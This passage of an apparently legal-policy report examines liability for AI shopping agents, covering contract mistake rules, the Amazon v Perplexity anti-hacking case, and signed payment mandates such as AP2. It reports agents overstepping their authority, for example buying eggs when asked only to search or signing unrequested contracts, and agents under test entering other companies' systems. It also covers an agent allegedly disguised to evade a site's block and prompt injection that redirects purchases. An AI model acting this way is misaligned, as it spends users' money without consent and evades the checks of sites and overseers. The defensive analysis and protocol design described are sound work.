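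Mance's approach seems the better reading. Article 8 applies only to automated contracting, where often nobody on either side is watching. If a supplier could rely on not having looked, the article would rarely help when two automated systems dealt with each other. On Mance's approach, the supplier could not enforce the purchase. But the office has already paid, so it would need another rule to recover its money, perhaps one on unauthorised payments.

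The US error rule gives a different answer because it depends on who made the error. Suppose the manager had ordered the paper herself at $40 a box and typed 250 instead of 1, so that the bill was also $10,000. If the website had no confirmation page and she acted promptly, she would have a good case for cancelling. But when her agent accepts a price of $10,000, she has not made an error in dealing with the supplier's software, so the rule doesn't apply.

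The office would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which the Act preserves. Under the American Law Institute's summary of US contract law, a court can release a party that was mistaken about a basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. This is more generous than the Singapore rule. But the office would not qualify if it had accepted the risk of the mistake, and the supplier would argue that it did so by letting an agent buy without supervision. The court would also have to decide whether the manager was mistaken about a price she had never thought about.

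If the supplier's agent had quoted $60 instead of $10,000, the office would almost certainly have to accept the purchase under both rules. Buyers often pay 50 percent too much, and a supplier has no reason to think they did so by mistake.

### When neither side could have expected the act

The other side can tell that something is wrong when a price is 250 times too high, but most out-of-scope actions look ordinary to outsiders. Suppose the office's agent signs the twelve-month paper contract at $150 a month, after refusing every such contract in tests. The manager had no reason to expect this, and the contract would look normal to the supplier.

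The office would meet the first condition of Article 8 but not the second, so it would owe the full $1,800. The Singapore majority would probably enforce the contract too, and so would Mance, because a reasonable supplier would see a normal order. The US error rule would not help the office either. A consumer in the same position might not have to pay under the European proposal, and the trader would then bear the loss unless it could recover it from the company that supplied the assistant.

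There is a good argument for making the office pay. It chose to use the agent, it benefits when the agent works well, and it could have put a limit on the card. The supplier could not see the manager's instruction or test her agent. Quoine was an easier case in this respect, because the exchange that had to compensate B2C2 had also made the mistake that started the trouble.

The argument is weaker when the office bought the agent from a provider and cannot inspect or change the model. UNCITRAL's guide recognises that users often have limited control over systems that other companies run, and the Model Law leaves them free to claim against the provider. In California the provider could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously. It could still argue that the contract was unforeseeable or rely on a limit in its terms of service, and if either argument succeeded, the office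 would have to pay the $1,800 bill itself.

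## Amazon v Perplexity: user consent against platform consent

In the examples so far, the sellers were willing to deal with the office's agent. Suppose instead that the cheapest printer paper is on an online marketplace whose terms ban AI agents. The office manager has an account there and tells her agent to use it. She could buy the paper herself, and the agent would buy exactly what she asked for. Her instruction gives the agent authority to act for her, but it doesn't settle whether the marketplace has to let the agent in.

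Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over this in court since November 2025. The case has mostly concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking statute, which applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Breaking it can be a crime, and victims can also sue. A company that sues must also show that the defendant obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary of the case by the law firm Cooley. The trial court decided the dispute on the word "authorization" and the appeal court on the word "accesses".

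### How the Comet Assistant shops

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* describes how it works, based on Perplexity's appeal brief. Suppose a user asks it to find printer paper on Amazon:

1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window, or a copy of the page's code, on the user's own computer.
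2. It sends an encrypted version to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers process it and send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular product.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries out the instruction, so Amazon receives the request from that computer.

Perplexity's servers therefore help to choose each step but never contact Amazon. Amazon's own expert conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity".

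Amazon also had trouble telling when the Assistant was shopping. A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the agent. Amazon identified and blocked the Assistant at first, but alleges that Perplexity then disguised it to get around the block.

In a cease-and-desist letter on October 31, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms allowed the company to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It also complained that Comet did not let customers add products to an existing delivery. Perplexity did not stop, and Amazon sued a few days later.

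### The March injunction and Facebook v Power Ventures

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. Judges decide whether to grant such an order, called a preliminary injunction, partly by which side seems likely to win.

Chesney accepted that Amazon's customers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts, but she still found Amazon likely to win. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) explains that she did so because of *Facebook v Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. Power ran a rival social network and used Facebook members' accounts with their consent. The court held that after Facebook told Power to stop, Power needed permission from both the members, who controlled their own pages, and Facebook, which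 kept the data on its servers.

The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and turns up at the bank with a shotgun. The friend's permission to open the box doesn't prevent the bank from keeping him out of the building. Amazon had likewise told Perplexity to leave, so on this reasoning the consent of Amazon's customers was no longer enough to authorize access.

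The comparison assumes that the software's maker is the visitor. Perplexity argued that its customers were the visitors, just as a person who shops in Apple's Safari browser visits Amazon herself, even if Safari fills in her address and card number. But Safari only enters details she has saved, whereas Perplexity's servers may choose which box of paper to click on, so the Assistant falls somewhere between Safari and the man at the bank.

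Perplexity appealed, and about a week later the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### The Ninth Circuit: the user accesses Amazon

On August 4, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services v Perplexity AI* (No. 26-1444). Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion.

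The judges read "access" as entering a computer system, then asked who had entered Amazon's. They ruled out the Assistant because the statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their conclusion that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", however advanced it is. The American Law Institute similarly views programs as instruments of their users.

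In the court's view, the user accessed Amazon "with the help of the Assistant". Perplexity did not access Amazon, because the company received screenshots and sent instructions but did not communicate with Amazon's servers.

MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon replied by comparing the users to intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon. This was a good reply, because if Perplexity's servers choose a click and the user's computer merely passes it on, the click looks at least partly like Perplexity's. But the judges decided that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by giving instructions in this way.

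The judges did not overrule *Power Ventures*. They noted that the earlier court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out directly on Facebook, without first passing through a member's computer. The rule requiring two permissions therefore still applies, but only after the site has shown that the defendant itself gained access.

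The judges also relied on the principle that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity break the law. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, and were not convinced by its security concerns.

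Amazon lost on California's computer crime statute for the same reason. That part of the ruling seems less secure because the statute also covers causing access, and Perplexity's instructions lead to requests that reach Amazon.

#### What the ruling left open

Chesney had ruled on whether a customer's permission is enough when the site objects. The Ninth Circuit did not reach that question because it found that Perplexity did not access Amazon. If a site can show that an agent's provider did gain access, *Power Ventures* still favours the site.

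The judges also declined to decide whether, on other facts, a provider might control its agent "in such a way as to gain entry" to a site's servers, and they did not say how much control that would take. They did not rule on contract or tort claims, which cover broken agreements and other civil wrongs. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

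The ruling could also expose the user to the criminal liability from which the judges wanted to protect her. If she is the one who accesses Amazon, then she is the one who needs authorisation. Suppose the marketplace tells the office manager that she may shop there only without an agent, and she sends one anyway. The marketplace could then argue that she herself entered without authorisation.

*Van Buren v United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, would make that argument difficult. A police sergeant who was entitled to use a licence plate database searched it for payment, which his department's policy forbade. The Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because a person either can or cannot enter a system, and the policy limited only what he could use the database for. It warned that the opposite reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

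A ban on agents seems to be a similar limit, since the manager's password still works and the marketplace objects only to how she shops. But the Supreme Court left open whether contracts and policies can ever make access unauthorized, or whether only technical barriers can. The manager is probably safe from the anti-hacking law, but she could lose her account for breaking the terms.

#### Back to the trial court

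On August 18 Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement was about how the Assistant reaches Amazon, the accusation matters a great deal, because the ruling applies only to the facts before the judges.

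### Agents that run on the provider's servers

Many agents do not use the customer's computer. Wu gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on a virtual computer that OpenAI supplies. When the agent opens a shop's website, the request comes from OpenAI's virtual computer.

Suppose two office managers with accounts on the same marketplace each tell an agent to buy the same box of paper, and both agents click the same buttons. One agent runs in the manager's own browser, and the other runs on its provider's servers. Under the August ruling, the first agent's provider has not accessed the marketplace. Cooley warns that the second agent's provider faces a greater legal risk because its agent does not use the customer's computer as a relay. The managers' intentions and the agents' actions do not explain this difference.

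The distinction could also encourage less safe designs. An agent on the manager's own machine may be able to read many files, including stray credentials like the token at PocketOS, that an agent on a separate computer couldn't read unless someone gave it access. A provider that moved its agent onto customers' computers to avoid lawsuits might make accidents like that one more likely. Hosting the agent is also risky, because the provider may have to store the customer's login details.

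A provider could also keep making every decision on its own servers and send only the last click through a customer's computer. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software while RMG helped relay their requests so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether the reasoning in *Perplexity* would have left Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers.

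He also mentions *Cablevision*, a case about a company whose equipment recorded television programmes for its customers. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. Applied to agents, that reasoning would treat the customer as the visitor even when the agent runs on the provider's servers. *Cablevision* was a copyright case, so it does not settle the matter, but it shows that courts need not decide who acted based on where the machine was.

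One practical advantage of the Ninth Circuit's approach is that a developer can check where its agent's requests come from before releasing the product, without guessing what a court will think of anyone's motives. The exception for providers with more control reduces that certainty. Goldman calls the limit "undefined and currently invisible", and expects inconsistent decisions and expensive lawsuits.

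### Wu's presumption of inherited authorisation

Wu, a former law firm attorney, proposes that courts ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, Wu would have courts presume that the provider inherits the user's authorisation, wherever the agent runs. The site could overcome this presumption by showing that the provider had used a particular visit for its own purposes.

Wu bases the presumption partly on agency law. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that an account holder's agents also have rights to use her account, but only to carry out her task. Wu also relies on *Van Buren* and on the principle that people should be able to tell beforehand whether an act is a crime, which matters here because a shopper usually can't tell which machine her agent runs on.

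An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Oracle v Rimini Street*, gives the proposal some support. Rimini provided technical help to Oracle's customers and downloaded support files for them with automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited. The court held that this did not violate California's computer crime statute, because the customers were entitled to the files and Oracle's terms restricted only how they were downloaded.

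The exception for a provider's own ends resembles the distinction an English court drew in *Joel v Morison* (1834) between a servant on his master's business and one on a "frolic of his own". If an agent logs in to buy paper and also copies the marketplace's prices for its provider's market research, the copying is the provider's frolic. Wu concludes that, on the evidence so far, Perplexity did nothing of this kind, since it used what the Assistant sent back to carry out customers' requests. He also thinks that disguising the Assistant made no difference, because the customers' logins remained valid and Amazon was blocking only their choice of software.

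#### Mixed motives and plain mistakes

Wu's test fits better with what a principal means by delegating a task, and it treats the two office managers' agents alike. It is harder to apply when both the provider and the user benefit, as when an agent buys the right paper from a seller that pays the agent's provider a commission. Wu would ask whether the provider went beyond what the user's request needed, but finding that out may take a lawsuit.

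A site also can't see the instruction the user gave. Wu answers that the site can examine the agent's requests on its own servers and obtain other evidence from the provider during a lawsuit. This would work for large-scale copying of prices, but a site would struggle to tell whether one unusual click came from the user's request, the provider's interest or a mistake.

Mistakes are the bigger problem. When agents overstepped in Qu and colleagues' tests, there was usually no sign that a provider benefited. If the office's agent enters the manager's account and changes the delivery address for all her colleagues, it has gone beyond her task but isn't acting for anyone else. Wu writes that the user's delegated rights cover only the task, but he would treat the agent's entry as authorised to the same extent as her own. The presumption would therefore protect the provider from a hacking claim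 over an act that the manager never authorised.

That result may be acceptable, because a bad purchase or a wrong address is a poor reason for a criminal charge. But it means that inherited authorisation, in Wu's sense, can't also serve as a test of what the agent was allowed to do for its principal. If an agent finds a colleague's password and uses it to open the colleague's account, the user has no right of access to pass on, and the presumption doesn't help the provider.

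### The case for letting platforms refuse

MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that Amazon, in its request for a rehearing, called agents "potentially destructive" and argued that site owners are in the best position to guard against what agents might do. The evidence in this case did not convince the Ninth Circuit, but the general argument is strong.

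Security is one reason the user's consent may not be enough. A customer can consent to risks to her own account, but her agent may also affect the site and its other users. A prompt injection in a product review, for example, could redirect thousands of customers' agents at once. The site would have to deal with the disputed orders, and the customers might never find out what had happened.

Agents that disguise themselves also make it harder to stop fraud. A shop may treat rapid, machine-like activity on an account as a sign that someone has stolen the password. If legitimate agents behave the same way and look like ordinary browsers, the shop has to block some real customers or let more thieves through.

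Automated traffic also costs sites money. Wu cites a 2022 case in which LinkedIn was blocking roughly 95 million automated attempts a day to copy its data. A person might compare five boxes of paper, but an agent could compare every box on the site each morning. Even if every customer had a good reason for this, the site would have to pay for the extra capacity.

Accounts can also contain other people's data. The manager's account may show her colleagues' home addresses, because she once sent them equipment there. She can decide what to do with her own shopping history, but her colleagues have not agreed to let an AI company process their addresses. A social network account raises the same problem because it may show friends' messages and photographs.

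These are good reasons for agents to identify themselves and for sites to be able to exclude dangerous ones, but weaker reasons for using a criminal statute, because sites can already block traffic, close accounts and sue for breach of contract. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief arguing that a broad reading of the CFAA would also threaten journalists and researchers who study online platforms with automated tools, often through accounts that volunteers have let them use.

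Wu notes that the evidence does not show Amazon closing any customer's account for using the Assistant. Amazon may prefer suing a competitor to losing customers. Or it may have been unable to tell reliably who was using the Assistant, which would make its contractual powers less useful than they appear. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would help Amazon detect them, and some payment systems now let merchants check that a customer sent the agent.

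#### Who gains from a right to refuse

Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earns money from advertising to shoppers, a business PPC Land values at $69 billion, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product may ignore the ads. Amazon's own agent feature, "Buy for Me", completes purchases on other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers.

If every platform could veto agents, a large one could admit only its own agent or charge competitors for access. Customers would then find it harder to use an agent to compare prices across shops, which is one of the most useful things agents can do. They could switch to a shop that accepts agents, but that is harder when one marketplace has most of the sellers they need.

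If platforms had no right to refuse AI agents, the agents could use the product listings, reviews and search tools a platform paid for without generating the advertising income that helps fund them. The platform might respond by raising its fees or hiding more of the site. Customers who shop without agents could then pay part of the cost.

The two sides can make a deal whichever of them has the right. A platform that can block agents can sell them access, and a platform that can't block them can offer faster checkout to agents that identify themselves. The legal rule therefore mainly affects who pays, though it matters more when bargaining is difficult, as it would be for a small developer that needed permission from thousands of shops. Some companies have started to open their sites to agents on agreed terms. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, launched a system in December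 2025 that lets agents find products and pay for them.

The day before Amazon filed its new complaint against Perplexity, it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove it from Muse and that Meta had declined. Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a public menu, but the office manager already has an account with the marketplace and is only sending an agent to use it.

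### Access that nobody intended

In all these disputes, a person wanted the agent to visit the site, but in July 2026, agents under test entered other companies' systems. The CFAA is a poor fit for such events because it requires intentional access. If the model is a tool, its goals do not count as anyone's intention, and the testers may have meant only to run a test. Even if they knew that an agent occasionally leaves its test environment, that would not mean they intended it to.

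The August ruling would not help much either. It treats the user as the one who gains access, which makes sense when she has asked the agent to shop on Amazon. But a tester who never mentioned the other company did not choose to enter its computers. A negligence claim would fit better, because the company would only have to show that the testers failed to take reasonable care and caused it harm.

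## Signed payment mandates: authority written for machines to check

In 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". A few minutes later he learned from a credit card alert that it had bought some, for $31.43.

Fowler's article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, describes how this happened. Operator needed to log in to grocery delivery services to search them, so Fowler supplied his logins without thinking about the credit cards saved on those sites. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, a tip, a priority fee and other charges made up the rest of the bill.

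Fowler had asked only for a search, so the purchase was out of scope. OpenAI told him it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The confirmation step depended on the agent it was supposed to restrain. Instacart presumably saw a logged-in customer with a valid card, and had no way to check whether he had approved the order.

Payment companies are developing ways for shops and payment firms to make that check before money moves. The main proposals use mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or do.

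### Who signs what in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is taking over work on the specification.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every language model involved as a potential attacker. Deterministic software therefore has to do all the checking.

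The checks use digital signatures and hashes. A signer uses a private key to sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A hash is a short value computed from a document, and it changes if the document does.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives five roles to the parties in a purchase. They are the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider such as the user's digital wallet, and a "trusted surface". The trusted surface is the screen on which the user approves things, and it must not involve a language model. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

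1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the items and prices.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate contains the merchant's signed record and its hash. The payment mandate contains the same hash, the merchant's name, the amount and the card.
3. The trusted surface shows both to the user. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
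4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant checks the signature, confirms that the hash matches the current cart, and asks its processor to take the payment.
6. The processor checks that the token is meant for this cart. It and the merchant then return signed receipts.

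If hidden text on a web page causes the agent to change the order from one box of paper to 20 after the user has approved it, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the order.

There are two mandates because the merchant needs to know what the user approved buying, while the payment firms need to know how much she approved paying. Neither has to see the other's document, but the shared hash lets someone link the two documents in a dispute.

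The protocol has two versions, which differ in whose key signs for the user. In one, a bank or other issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with her key. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key after obtaining her consent, and merchants have to trust that it did. The second version is simpler to set up, but it provides weaker evidence if the user later denies approving a purchase. The signature proves only that the provider's system recorded an approval, and the provider may be the company she is complaining about.

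### Buying while the user is away

A user who wants an agent to buy concert tickets when they go on sale signs "open" mandates, because the agent can't ask her to approve a finished cart. These mandates set conditions on the future purchase. Before she signs, the agent has to state its interpretation of what she wants it to buy. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them.

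When the agent finds something suitable, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that particular cart. It sends these to the merchant and the payment firms together with the relevant open mandates. The merchant checks that the cart meets every condition about the goods, and the payment firms check that it meets every condition about money. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a condition that the checking software does not recognise counts as failed. A merchant that is unsure, for example because the request does not name a specific product, can require the user to come back and confirm.

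The agent shows each merchant only the conditions it needs. If a mandate lists five suppliers, each one can see its own name without learning who the others are.

The agent might send the same open mandate to two suppliers at once. Each would find it valid, and the office would pay twice. The protocol forbids an agent to reuse a mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, and requires software outside the language model to enforce this. Payment firms may reject overlapping mandates but do not have to, so this limit depends partly on the agent's harness.

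### The printer-paper instruction as a mandate

The office manager told her agent to "keep us stocked with printer paper, under $200 a month". The table shows one way to write this as a pair of open mandates, using the protocol's standard fields and assuming paper costs about $40 a box.

| Field | Value | What the manager said |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Two named suppliers | Nothing |
| Acceptable items | Product codes for two kinds of paper | "Printer paper" |
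| Quantity | Four boxes | "Keep us stocked" |
| Maximum payment | $199.99 | "Under $200" |
| Recurrence | Monthly, at most 12 times | "A month" |
| Total budget | $2,400 | Nothing directly |
| Payment method | The office card | Nothing directly |
| Agent's key | The office agent's public key | Nothing |
| Expiry | One year after signing | Nothing |

Someone had to add most of these values, and some of them change what the agent may do. The recurrence field requires a month between payments, so the agent cannot place two $90 orders in the same month, which the manager's words allowed. The quantity must match exactly, so the supplier has to reject an order for three boxes, even if that is all the office needs in August. The $540 order for three months' paper would fail too, and the manager may or may not have wanted that.

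Standing instructions also seem to fit the protocol less well than single purchases. The recurrence field lets an agent reuse a payment mandate each month, but the rule against paying twice forbids the agent from presenting the same mandate again after a successful purchase. The documentation does not explain how to reconcile the field with the rule.

The documentation is inconsistent even about the price field. It defines the maximum payment in whole cents, so $199.99 becomes 19999, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which apparently means dollars. If one program reads the field as cents and another reads it as dollars, their limits will differ by a factor of 100.

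#### Terms a machine can check

Software can easily check the price, the merchant, the product code and the expiry date. The twelve-month contract at $150 a month is harder to check, because no standard field covers the length of a commitment. The mandate would block the contract if the supplier gave it a separate product code, but if the supplier used the ordinary code for paper and put the commitment in its terms of sale, the first payment could pass every check.

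A developer could define a new condition, such as "no commitment longer than one month", and a procedure for checking it. But suppliers whose software did not recognise the condition would have to reject the order. Until many suppliers supported it, adding it to a mandate would lead to more failed purchases or more requests for the manager's approval.

Revocation is only partly checkable. The documentation recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates, but it does not require merchants to check whether a user has withdrawn one. If the manager tells her agent to stop buying paper, the agent's authority ends immediately, but the signed mandate remains valid. A faulty agent could still present it to a supplier, and it would pass the supplier's checks, so she might have to block the card to stop the purchase.

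Making mandates expire quickly reduces this problem. The protocol recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. That suits a single purchase, but "keep us stocked" needs a mandate that lasts months, and the manager may change her mind in that time.

#### Terms that need judgement

Suppose the manager adds that the agent should choose "a sensible brand". A supplier's software cannot check a cart against that instruction. Someone has to turn it into a list of products, and that person decides which brands count as sensible.

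In this protocol, the agent drafts the mandates, including the list of products, after working out what the user wants. The specification leaves open how it should do that. The agent's interpretation, which was already the uncertain part, therefore determines the limits on its own authority. The manager can catch a mistake on the approval screen, and checking one mandate is much less work than checking every order. But she would have to notice a bad brand in the list or realise that it leaves out the paper she likes.

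Other terms depend on facts outside the cart. A supplier cannot tell whether the office is running low on paper or whether another shop is cheaper.

### A valid mandate for a bad purchase

If Instacart had required a mandate, Operator could not have bought the eggs, because Fowler had not approved one. However, the protocol helps only where a shop uses it. Operator used a saved card on an ordinary website, and an agent that can still pay that way does not need a mandate.

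Suppose Fowler had told the agent to find the cheapest eggs, then signed a mandate to buy a dozen for less than $35. The same $31.43 purchase could have met every condition of the mandate, even if another shop would have delivered a dozen for $25. A valid mandate would prove that he had delegated a purchase of this kind, but not that this purchase served his purpose.

AP2's documentation makes the more modest claim that the conditions limit the damage when an agent chooses badly. This is useful, and the conditions apply the principle of least privilege in more detail than most payment cards allow. An agent with the mandate in the table could buy the wrong paper every month for a year, but it could not spend $10,000 on a single box.

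The law firm FBT Gibbons argues that machine-readable permissions are not the same as legal authority. In its example, a user tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The usual toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The agent followed its substitution rule and stayed below its spending limit, but the user can still say that "the usual toner" did not cover a new seller or the extra delivery charge.

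A signed mandate is better evidence of authority than settings that a product team chose, because the user has seen and approved its terms. The agent's actual authority still depends on everything else the user has told it. For example, she may have said in June that she was finished with one of the two suppliers named in the mandate.

The mandate helps the supplier more clearly than it helps the manager. Apparent authority must come from the manager, and a mandate signed with her key does, unlike an agent's own assurance that it may buy. A supplier that checked the mandate and stayed within its terms could reasonably believe that the agent had authority, and the office would have trouble refusing to pay. The supplier's position is less certain if the agent's provider signed instead because, as FBT Gibbons points out, a merchant may then be relying on signals from a platform and not on anything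 the principal communicated.

### Verifiable Intent and OAuth scopes

Mastercard announced a similar system, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026, developed with Google and designed to work with AP2 and other protocols. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes the specification as draft version 0.1.

Verifiable Intent uses a chain of signed credentials in which the card's issuer vouches for the user, the user delegates to the agent, and the agent signs for the purchase. Because the chain starts with the issuer, a merchant needs to trust the agent's provider less. AP2 allows that arrangement but also accepts a provider's signature. When the user is absent, Verifiable Intent is meant to give merchants enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

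Its guarantee has the same limit as AP2's. *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (Pico, 2026) cites the specification's own acknowledgement that proof of the cardholder's authorisation does not show that the agent can be trusted. Pico is promoting a product meant to fill this gap, but the observation is sound.

#### Why ordinary scopes are coarse

Most online services already let users delegate access through a system called OAuth. When someone connects a scheduling app to her calendar, the calendar service shows her a list of permissions, called scopes, such as reading events or creating them. If she agrees, the service gives the app a token limited to those scopes.

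A scope usually names a type of data and a type of action. A marketplace might offer one scope for viewing orders and another for placing them. The second scope wouldn't specify an amount, product or purpose, so an agent that held it could order anything on the site. The service writes its scopes before it knows what any user will want, and one short list has to serve everybody. It could offer hundreds of narrower scopes, but few users would read a consent screen that listed them.

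A draft published through the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, would add fields to OAuth tokens to identify the agent and describe its task, its limits, the chain of people and programs that delegated to it, and when a human must be involved. These tokens could cover actions that payment mandates leave out, such as changing office printer settings. But the service that receives a token still has to interpret it. Software can enforce a limit of four orders a month, but if the task is described as "restocking paper", the service would have to determine whether that includes toner.

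### When an agent exceeds its authority over a bank account

A mandate can help show that an agent overspent, but the law determines who bears the loss. In the United States, the main rule for transfers from consumers' bank accounts is Regulation E, which limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E* quotes the definition of an unauthorised transfer, which covers a transfer by "a person other than the consumer without actual authority" if the consumer receives no benefit from it.

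The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told her bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The official commentary applies this exception to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. Suppose a woman lends her brother a debit card and tells him, but not her bank, that he may spend only $50 on groceries. If he spends $500, she is liable for the full $500.

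The rule resembles the one that made Rachael pay for Sam's batteries. It is well settled for people, but neither the definition nor the commentary mentions AI agents.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as the consumer's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity. The consumer would then have made the transfer herself, so it would not be unauthorised. Or the court could decide that the agent's provider made the transfer. The provider is an organisation, but the consumer gave it access to her account, so the exception would probably apply. When an agent simply overspends, both approaches leave her unable to recover the loss from her bank, though she might still have a claim against the provider.

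The outcome is less clear in two other situations:

- **The consumer never authorised any payment.** Suppose Fowler had saved a debit card instead of a credit card. The commentary describes someone who receives both a means of access and authority to make transfers, but he had given Operator access only for a search. The exception itself mentions only access, so a bank could still rely on it. The bank could also argue that he benefited, if the eggs arrived.
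- **An attacker redirects the agent.** According to OBA's *Reg E FAQs*, a bankers' association's summary of official guidance, transfers by someone who obtained the means of access through fraud are unauthorised. But a thief who uses hidden text to make an agent pay him never obtains the card or its number. The consumer would have a good argument that the thief made the transfer. Her bank could reply that her own tool made it, or a provider to which she had given access.

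Regulation E also applies only to accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes, so it would not protect the office manager's company account. Credit cards, including the one used to buy Fowler's eggs, come under separate rules.

#### Limits that the bank or the shop can read

Signed mandates might change the consumer's position, because they can show a payment firm a limit that was previously given only to the agent. Suppose a consumer's bank receives a mandate with a $200 maximum and still pays $500. She could argue that the bank had notice that the agent had no authority to spend the extra $300. This argument stretches the wording of the exception, which concerns a consumer who has withdrawn a person's authority, not one who has capped it. But it would be odd if the bank could check the limit, ignore it and still charge her the extra $300.

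European contract law is by default more favourable to users. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that in most European civil law systems, an act beyond an agent's powers generally does not bind the principal, although apparent authority can change this. The European Union's planned digital identity wallets could hold a statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person, and a shop could verify it online. A shop that had seen this limit would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent could spend €300. A shop that had never asked for the statement might have a stronger argument, so the legal value of these records will depend partly on whether courts expect shops to check them.

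### Adoption by late 2026

Companies have been quicker to support these standards than consumers have been to let agents make payments. Sixty organisations endorsed AP2 at its launch, according to Eco. But PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56 percent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, while only 37 percent would let one authorise payments. In a Mastercard report, one person in ten was willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. The two payment figures probably differ because people can imagine approving a payment that an agent has prepared, which is less risky than letting it buy alone.

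Merchants also face many competing standards. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns them not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. In September 2026 Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). The following month EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, was developing a shared service for records of what consumers have authorised. Shops, banks and card networks could look up these records before, during or after a payment. That could eventually make withdrawn permissions easier to detect, if users could cancel the shared record and everyone had to check it.

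Disputes about agents' purchases are hard to count. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records an agent's purchase of eggs for Fowler, but he was a journalist who could report it in his newspaper column. FBT Gibbons expects ordinary customers' complaints to arrive as fraud claims or chargebacks. Merchants usually answer a chargeback by showing that the customer was logged in, the payment went through and the goods arrived. All of that can be true even when an agent bought something its user did not want.

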